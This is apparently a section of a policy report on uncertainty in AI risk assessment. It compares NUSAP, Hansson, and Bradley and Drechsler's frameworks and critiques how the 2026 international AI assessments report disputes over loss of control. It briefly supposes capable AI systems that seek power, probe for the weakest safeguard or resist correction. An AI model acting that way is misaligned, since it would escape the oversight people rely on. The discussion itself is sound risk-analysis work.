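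*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies the idea of recording uncertainties by stage to AI. In its "uncertainty tracing", assessors document the uncertainties at each step, from their estimates of harm to how risks spread and interact, so that later readers can audit the assumptions. Assessors could keep such a record for loss of control even if they had only arguments to work with, provided they first agreed on the steps.

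### Where a number comes from

NUSAP, a notation from the 1990s, attaches uncertainty to a single quantity. As *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) explains, an analyst adds five qualifiers, whose initials form the name: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. In the dike town's estimate that each metre of water destroys 10% of a house's value, the numeral is 10, the unit is per cent of value per metre, and the spread is 5 to 15. The assessment is an expert's view of how reliable the figure is. The pedigree describes how people produced the figure and how good its scientific basis is. Analysts score the pedigree on several criteria, each with a five-point scale.

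None of this requires a model of flooding. The 10% would have the same pedigree whether it was a parameter in a formula or a fact in a newspaper article. The method can also be applied to a premise, because the criteria depend on the type of claim being examined. The table below uses four invented criteria, with invented scores from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Criterion | Share of house value lost per metre | Premise 4 of the power-seeking argument |
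|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | 3: records of past floods | 1: tests of existing, weaker systems |
| Method | 3: a standard damage survey | 1: one author's considered judgement |
| Theory | 3: engineers know how water damages houses | 0 to 3, depending on who scores it |
| Chance to check the answer | 4: the next flood | 1: incidents that show part of the behaviour |

The first two rows are useful even to people who disagree about the conclusion. Soares and a superforecaster could probably both accept that Carlsmith's 65% is based on judgement rather than a survey. The rows also show readers what kind of evidence is behind the number, which they couldn't tell from the number alone, since 65% looks equally precise whether it comes from a thousand trials or a few hours of thought.

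The original dispute returns in the theory row. A scorer who thinks power is useful for almost any goal might give the theory a 3, while one who thinks "goals" is the wrong word for what happens inside an AI system might give it a 0. If a panel published the average of 1.5, readers would assume the theory was half-developed, when the scorers disagree about whether it is a theory of the right thing. The panel would do better to publish both scores with the reasons for each.

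The choice of scorers therefore matters a great deal. NUSAP comes from Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who also developed "post-normal science", an approach to policy questions where facts are uncertain and values are disputed. One of its principles is that people beyond the usual experts should help judge the evidence. Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* applies this approach to European rules on AI. A wider panel for pedigree scores would make it harder for one school of thought to score its own work, but it would probably also widen the range of scores in the theory row.

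Statement A suits NUSAP well because it is about a number and researchers can describe how they got it. B also becomes a quantity once somebody chooses a unit, such as the percentage of companies that fix a known flaw within a month. C can't have a numeral until somebody defines power and sets a date, though analysts could score the evidence for it without a numeral. D isn't a quantity. Analysts could score the claims behind each picture of AI, but the scores would not settle which picture to use. For example, the historical evidence on how factories adopted electricity may have an excellent pedigree, but a critic who thinks AI is unlike electricity can accept the history and still raise an undercutting defeater by denying that it is a guide to AI.

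### Uncertainty about a decision

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a choice that somebody has to make. Hansson (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Great Uncertainty*, was concerned with cases where decision-makers lack much more than probabilities. He distinguishes four components:

- Demarcation: it is unclear what the options are.
- Consequences: nobody knows what would follow from at least one option.
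- Reliance: it is unclear whether to trust information from other people, such as experts.
- Values: the decision-maker has not settled precisely enough what matters.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a licence before companies release a highly capable AI system. A and B are both about consequences, since the benefit of a licence depends partly on how much the system would help criminals and how quickly defenders would catch up. C is also about consequences, but it raises a problem of reliance too, because recognised experts may disagree, or people may disagree about who the experts are. Both happened in the 2023 study of AI forecasts, where most of the sceptics had good forecasting records and the concerned participants had specialist knowledge, so a minister who read it would have to decide which qualification to trust.

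D becomes a question about demarcation, because the two sides want different measures on the list of options. The government can include both sets without deciding who is right, which is practical progress that the model-based schemes did not offer. It still has to divide its budget between them, and classifying D as a demarcation question does not help with that.

*Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) argues that risk analysis had little to contribute to debates about nanotechnology, which barely existed at the time, because the tools of risk analysis suit well-defined dangers from familiar technologies. Critics feared tiny self-replicating machines, and enthusiasts hoped for devices that would clear blocked arteries, but nobody knew whether either could be built. Hansson thought that in such cases the structure and validity of arguments matter more than specialist estimates.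 He also noticed that each side saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions more readily than in its own.

Much of the debate consisted of what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments, which say that people should not develop technology A because it can lead to outcome B, and B would be bad. Such an argument can be reasonable. If a visitor to an arms factory points a newly made pistol at his own head for fun, "it might be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent a possible disaster for almost any action, so Hansson proposes two tests.

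In the test of alternative effects, one looks for an opposite outcome of A that is at least as plausible and as important. For example, a brain implant that might let someone control another person's behaviour might also let a paralysed person move again. An equally important benefit cancels the argument against the implant but does not show that anyone should build it. In the test of alternative causes, one asks whether a comparable outcome is just as plausible without A. The fear that nanotechnology would widen inequality does poorly on this test, because any useful new technology might do the same.

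These tests can be applied to arguments about AI. The worry that AI will increase inequality faces the same difficulty as it did for nanotechnology, unless someone shows that AI increases inequality more than other technologies do. The argument from C does better, since an AI system cannot seize power if nobody builds it. But it supports a general halt much better than a halt by one company, because loss of control may be almost as plausible as before if that company's competitors continue. The test of alternative effects is harder to apply, because people disagree about whether advanced AI is as likely to prevent disasters as to cause them.

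These tests apply only where nobody has useful information about probabilities. That was a fair description of nanorobots in 2005, but it no longer fits statement A, for which researchers have test results and expert estimates. Statement C is somewhere in between, because researchers can test existing systems but not the more capable ones that the argument is about.

### Applications to AI

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), which draws on Hansson's work, applies a related analysis to AI systems. It borrows three components of risk from the study of natural disasters. Hazard is the source of the harm, exposure is who or what it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily they would be harmed. For a volcano, these might be the eruption, the number of people living nearby and the lack of an evacuation plan.

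The components explain how AI systems can be risky for different reasons. A system that detects skin cancer has a high hazard, because a missed diagnosis can kill. A system that recommends videos does less harm to each user but has enormous exposure. A robot that keeps older people company may be fairly harmless and have few users, but those users are especially vulnerable. Each component also suggests a remedy, even where nobody can estimate the risk. A regulator who cannot list every misuse of a language model can still keep it out of medical diagnosis, or let only a small number of people use it at first. Zanotti and colleagues concede that a small trial may miss harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, and that a larger trial is more informative but also more dangerous.

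A companion piece, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), adds a distinction between uncertainty that people can usefully quantify and severe uncertainty, which they cannot. It argues that general-purpose AI systems, which can do many tasks their developers did not plan, involve severe uncertainty in all three components. Its example is close to statement A. Once people know that a system can write code, they can foresee that criminals will use it to write malicious software, but it is unclear how anyone could assign a probability to this before the system is in wide use.

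Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattack partly answer this. By the end of 2025, they included expert estimates for individual steps, even for AI systems that did not yet exist. Those estimates may not be meaningful, given how much the human and simulated experts differed. Because the line between quantifiable and severe uncertainty can move as people build models, an analyst should date her entries.

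A and C concern hazard, C with severe uncertainty, and B concerns vulnerability. This extends Zanotti and colleagues' scheme beyond its intended use, because they deliberately focus on everyday risks and not on human extinction, and C fits it less well. A capable system that sought power might look for the weakest safeguard, whereas an earthquake strikes strong and weak buildings alike. The system's hazard would then depend on other people's vulnerability, and assessors could not estimate the two separately. Much of the disagreement in D is also about this. The ordinary-technology view suits the three components well, because it treats AI as a hazard that society can prepare for, while the agent view gives a reason to doubt that they are separate.

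### States, options and consequences

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, offer the most precise of the decision-based schemes. They start from a table of the kind that the statistician Leonard Savage used in the 1950s. Its rows are the options, its columns are possible states of the world, and each cell holds a consequence. For the licensing decision, a very small version might be:

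| | Capable AI systems seek power | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Require a licence | Inspectors may stop dangerous systems | Useful systems arrive later |
| Do not require one | People may lose control | Useful systems arrive sooner |

State uncertainty is doubt about which column is true. Option uncertainty is doubt about what an option would lead to in a given column, which the table marks with the word "may". Ethical uncertainty is doubt about how much a consequence matters, such as how to weigh a delayed medicine against a small chance of disaster. State-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the columns cover everything that could happen.

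Uncertainties also differ in severity. An uncertainty is mild if the decision-maker has enough information for a precise judgement, severe if she can make only a partial or imprecise one, and amounts to ignorance if she has no relevant information. Severity applies to values as well as facts, so a decision-maker can be severely uncertain about how bad an outcome would be even if she knows exactly what would happen.

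C is severe state uncertainty here. A is milder state uncertainty, if the government adds columns for how much AI helps criminals. B is largely option uncertainty, because the speed at which defenders adapt depends partly on what the government does. D fits state-space uncertainty, since a supporter of the ordinary-technology view would want the columns to describe how fast institutions adapt instead.

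The government could satisfy both sides with four columns, one for each combination of power-seeking or not and fast or slow institutions. D would then look like ordinary state uncertainty. But somebody would have to estimate the chance that systems seek power *and* institutions absorb them, a combination neither side has thought much about. Bradley and Drechsler argue more generally that people can convert one kind of uncertainty into another, but usually only by making it more severe. Bradley and Drechsler compare this to sweeping dirt from one part of a carpet to another.

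An analyst can eliminate option uncertainty by defining each state as a list of what every option would lead to, but the number of states then grows quickly. With three options and four possible consequences for each, there are 4³, or 64, states, and she needs a probability for each one. Most of each list describes what would have happened if the government had chosen differently, which no one will ever observe.

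She can also add a column for "anything else", but this has the same drawback as the "none of the above" model in an average. If the consequences themselves might be of a kind nobody has imagined, Bradley and Drechsler think that no conversion works, and that it is still largely an open question what a rational person should do then.

Their scheme still relies on a model, because a table that connects options and states to consequences is a small representation of how the world works. Where an uncertainty belongs depends on how the analyst draws the table. For example, the dike town might be unsure whether a higher dike would attract builders. This is option uncertainty if the columns describe only the river, but state uncertainty if they also describe how builders respond to the dike. The Walker locations had the same weakness. The difference is that people now have to agree on a list of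 options and outcomes, which may be easier than agreeing on the mechanism that connects them.

*Expanding the Uncertainty Toolkit for Risk Analysis* (2025) describes three orders of uncertainty. First-order uncertainty is the subject of risk assessment itself, second-order uncertainty is mainly what remains after the assessment, and third-order uncertainty, or "metauncertainty", concerns the whole way of thinking about risk. A, B and C would normally be first-order. D would often be third-order, because the two sides disagree about what sort of thing they are assessing. Calling D third-order would stop an analyst from treating it as another gap in the data, but it would not distinguish a dispute about agents and technologies from any other dispute about how to think about risk.

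### What is lost without a model

The table below shows where the test statements go in each of the main schemes.

| Scheme | Attaches to | A: one attack step | B: defenders' speed | C: power-seeking | D: agent or technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBL | Parts of a study | Data or expert judgement | Data or expert judgement | Expert judgement | Context |
| Skinner and colleagues | Tasks in an assessment | Extrapolation | System, variability | Extrapolation, language | Language, model and decision |
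| EFSA | Inputs and method | Inputs | Inputs, or method if omitted | Inputs or method | Method |
| NUSAP | A quantity | Full entry | Full entry, once it has a unit | Pedigree only, until defined | No entry |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Components of a risk | Hazard | Vulnerability | Hazard, severe | No entry |
| Hansson | A decision | Consequences | Consequences | Consequences, reliance | Demarcation |
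| Bradley and Drechsler | A decision table | State, mild | Option | State, severe | State space |

Most of the schemes have an entry for D, which the cyber models lacked, but almost none lets a reader work out how much an entry affects the final result. With the dike formula, a reader could raise the share of value lost from 10% to 15% and see expected damage rise by half. Entries such as "expert judgement" or "extrapolation" do not allow a similar test. An assessor who follows Skinner and colleagues can rank tasks by their level of uncertainty but, as in the Walker matrix, a highly uncertain task may matter little to the conclusion.

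NUSAP has the same limitation, because it has no rule for carrying a pedigree score through to an outcome. If premises 3 and 6 of the power-seeking argument both had weak pedigrees, their scores would give a reader no reason to examine one before the other. Carlsmith's chain of premises gives a reason to start with premise 3, because certainty that it is true would raise his total from 5.1% to 12.8%, while certainty that premise 6 is true would raise it only to 5.4%. Premise 6 still matters, since lowering the probability of either premise would lower the total in proportion. Pedigree scores are therefore most useful when somebody has also written down how the quantities combine.

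Assessors can skip the calculation and judge the overall effect directly. *The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s Approaches to Providing Guidance on Uncertainty* says that assessors cannot quantify every source of uncertainty separately, but should express the combined effect of as many as possible in numbers. A panel on loss of control could do this without a shared model, as the forecasters did in 2023 when they gave their probabilities of catastrophe. But if new evidence about B arrived, a reader could not update the panel's figure without asking the experts again.

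The decision-based schemes lose different things without a model. A government can use Hansson's categories to see that its list of options is incomplete, but they contain no outcome to which anyone could trace a doubt. Bradley and Drechsler keep the consequences, so people can use their table for calculations even when they cannot agree on probabilities. One rule they discuss is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. The town official could apply it to the underground wall against seepage. Without the wall, she expects to lose €1.2 million a year if the engineer is right and €12 million if the geologist is. With it, she expects to lose €4.2 million in either case, including the cost of the wall, so the rule favours building it. Bradley and Drechsler consider the rule arguably too cautious, but she can apply it without deciding how much weight to give each expert.

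But she could not have applied it without their two formulas, which produce the €1.2 million and the €12 million. The licensing table has words in the same cells. Someone could replace "people may lose control" with a probability and a cost, but if the probability was 5%, the table would not show whether it came from weak inspections, deceptive systems or slow governments, so no one could tell from it which of them to work on. The tracing proposed in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* is meant to list the assumptions and capture their compound effect. For loss of control, assessors could start on the list now, but to calculate the compound effect they would have to write down how one assumption affects the next.

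## How can an international assessment report a dispute over which model applies?

Most ministers will learn about disputes over AI risk from assessments that summarise other people's research. Two appeared in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts, some nominated by governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the Panel, but the two reports treat disagreement quite differently.

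The UN General Assembly founded the Panel through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel's assessments are meant to synthesise and analyse existing research, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. The Panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and will publish a first comprehensive report in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

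Members endorse the preliminary report as a whole, without having to accept every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning not unanimous), so a reader cannot tell whether all 40 members supported a particular sentence or only 25 did. Bengio and colleagues also warn that their text does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor, including the chair. They do say that contributors disagree about how quickly AI will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether safeguards will be adequate.

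The Panel does not state a scheme for classifying uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues do not introduce one when they explain their approach, and in the passages below they use ordinary words such as "plausible". Near the end of its report, the Panel lists seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity and jobs but not loss of control.

### Loss of control

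Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might hold both views, so the wording does not show how far apart the experts are.

The disagreement supposedly comes from three factors: what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy them. All three have to be present, so this is a short conjunctive model, like Carlsmith's chain of premises. If everyone accepts it, the disagreement is within-model. The section's two sceptical arguments, that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, both fit the model.

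Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that "superintelligence" is an incoherent concept does not fit any of the three factors, and the section does not mention it. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the project and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, so the contributors probably knew about the objection. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the sceptics have low estimates for the three factors or reject the factors themselves.

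A footnote limits the section to "active" loss of control and excludes the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for more and more decisions until they no longer control important parts of society. In the Walker matrix, this is a choice about context. Readers can easily miss it and might then mistake an expert who worries mainly about passive loss of control for a sceptic.

The Panel says the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. It mentions no disagreement about this, although Bengio and colleagues had described one five months earlier. The Panel's members may have agreed with each other, and they may also have meant something milder. Losing control of "one or more AI agents" could include an incident like the later break-in at Hugging Face, whereas Bengio and colleagues count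 only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A sceptic could accept the Panel's sentence and still reject the more extreme scenario. This passage is also undetermined, because its wording fits both explanations.

### The pace of progress

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, or shortages of data and energy to slow progress. Others expect progress to accelerate as AI systems help with AI research. As written, this is a between-model disagreement, because only the second group's account includes a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up the development of its successors. But someone could accept both the loop and the shortages, and would then need to know only which is stronger.

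The assessment also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say there is little consensus on which is most likely. They do not say how many experts favour each one, or why.

They do give numbers for one part of the dispute. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. It rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems would do better than human researchers on month-long projects. (This must be the superforecasters' figure, since the experts' was already higher.)

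The assessment does not give the experts' answer on the same assumption, which would show where the two groups disagree. If that answer was 22%, their disagreement would mostly be about whether AI systems will become that capable. If it was 50%, they would also disagree about how much such systems would speed up research, and they might have different models of how research works.

### Jobs and growth

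In the clearest of these passages, Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect AI to have modest effects on employment, while others think it could greatly reduce both employment and wages. They trace the dispute partly to two assumptions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. This is mainly a within-model disagreement, because an economist could represent both assumptions as numbers in one model. The passage would be even more useful if it gave the values each side has in mind.

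The Panel reports that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions.

That may be true, but the two findings may not cover comparable workers. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment, and report the declines only among people early in their careers. The contrast could therefore come from differences in age, institutions, or both. The source of the disagreement is undetermined until someone compares the same age group on the same measure in both countries.

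The Panel also says that economic forecasts for AI "span an order of magnitude". Low forecasts are that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate forecasts are that it will raise gross domestic product by 5% to 7% over the same period. In a full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold. Although these forecasts are of different quantities, a tenfold rise is an increase of 900%, more than 100 times the intermediate figure.

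The Panel is also unclear about which outcome was forecast in a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. It gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote gives the same figure as total productivity growth, only part of which would come from AI.

The footnote adds that the vast majority of the experts' disagreement is "within scenarios, not between them", meaning that experts who assume the same progress in AI still disagree about its economic effects. These experts do not necessarily share a model. Two economists can assume the same AI systems but have different theories of how businesses and workers will respond. It is therefore also undetermined whether this disagreement is about which model applies.

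### Would the IPCC's language help?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has standard terms for uncertainty. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they also use a likelihood scale, in which "likely" means at least 66%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

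A scale like this would have prevented the confusion over "implausible", since readers could have looked up the probability the word stood for. The scale helps less when experts have different models. Suppose the dike town's official wants to describe the chance of at least one flood in the next 50 years.

| Estimate | Chance of a flood in 50 years | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's model | 10% | Very unlikely |
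| Geologist's model | 64% | About as likely as not |
| Average with equal weights | 37% | About as likely as not |

If she publishes only the average, she uses the same words as the geologist, and readers don't see the engineer's view. If she adds "low confidence", readers will learn that the evidence is weak or that experts disagree, but not that they disagree about a layer of sand under the dike. "Medium evidence, low agreement" is more informative, but it would also describe two engineers who accept one model and disagree about how often the river rises.

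Authors can use the IPCC's terms to express doubt about an analysis if they name the analysis in the finding. The IPCC did this for sea level in 2021. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. That range left out some poorly understood processes that could make ice sheets collapse faster. It also stated separately, with low confidence, that because of those processes a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

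An assessment of AI could use confidence terms in the same way, for example to rate a finding that holds only if AI systems do not resist correction. Its writers would first have to decide which analyses to name.

### A reporting order

The following order combines ideas from the schemes and disputes already described. Neither assessment uses it, and none of the typologies includes all of it.

1. Define the outcome, including whom it affects and by when. This would have exposed the problem with the American and Danish figures.
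2. List the models and arguments in play, and say who holds them. Include those that do not produce a number.
3. Locate each uncertainty under a named model. "A parameter in the power-seeking argument" is informative, but "a parameter" is not.
4. Mark the disputes that arise only between models, such as whether a concept makes sense, and say what evidence might help.
5. Give the result of each model before any pooled figure. If there is a pooled figure, state the weights.

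The loss-of-control passage shows the difference. In summary, the original reads:

Some experts find loss of control implausible, and others find it likely enough to merit attention. They disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

A version that follows the five steps might read:

The outcome considered here is an existential catastrophe by 2070, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways their developers did not intend. Gradual over-reliance on AI is a separate outcome. Carlsmith treats advanced AI systems as agents with objectives. He put the risk at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% in 2022. Other people who assessed his argument gave figures from 0.5% to 77%, partly because they defined dangerous systems differently. The main uncertainties within his argument are whether developers can prevent unintended power-seeking,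 and whether people could contain it after the first serious damage. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a normal technology that spreads through society in stages, and they give no probability for this outcome. The main uncertainties within their account are how fast organisations adopt AI and how well they adapt their safeguards. The two accounts differ on whether to analyse advanced AI as an agent or as an ordinary technology, and on whether "superintelligence" is a coherent idea. It would help to test whether better containment still works on more capable agents. There is no pooled figure, because only one account includes a probability.

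The new version describes a narrower outcome than loss of control in general, because it uses the outcome that Carlsmith and his reviewers estimated. An assessment that also covered milder or slower outcomes would need a separate entry for each.

### Objections

The new version is several times as long as the original, and Bengio and colleagues have eight categories of risk to cover. But most passages would not need all five steps. In the dispute about work, economists could share a model, so it would be enough to define the outcome and give each side's assumptions. All five steps are worth the space when rival models would lead a government to do different things.

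Another objection is that setting two accounts side by side makes them look equally well supported. Naming the people who hold each account helps a little, but popularity is weak evidence. Assessors would also have to describe the evidence for each account and say when one has much more. Ranges need similar care. The 0.5% and the 77% each come from one person, so a fuller version would add that a group of superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1%. Leaving out the less popular account is also risky, as the reliance on a single model at Schiphol showed.

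Someone also has to decide which accounts to include. A majority on a panel could exclude a rival account, or a government could press for one that suited its industry. Published criteria for inclusion would make both harder. For instance, an account might qualify if it is written down, it is relevant to the defined outcome, and its supporters can say what evidence would count against it.

Such rules would still favour people with the time and money to publish. The Panel notes that evidence on AI's impacts comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and the same is probably true of written accounts of AI's risks. Supporters of each account could draft its description and opponents could check it. This seems feasible because the two sides understood each other well in the 2023 forecasting study. Panel members could also endorse the whole text and say which accounts they accept.

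The hardest objection to rebut is that a minister needs one answer. But neither assessment recommends policies, so she has to make the decision herself anyway. If she received only a pooled figure, it would depend on weights someone else chose. Assessors could instead tell her which decisions would be the same under every account, which probably include improving incident reporting.

When the accounts support different decisions, assessors can sometimes calculate how probable one account must be to change the decision. The town's underground wall costs €3 million a year and saves €10.8 million a year if the geologist is right, so it is worth building if the official thinks he has more than a 28% chance of being right. She can judge that without settling on an exact probability. Nobody can do the same calculation for loss of control until supporters of both accounts estimate how much a given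 measure would reduce the risk.
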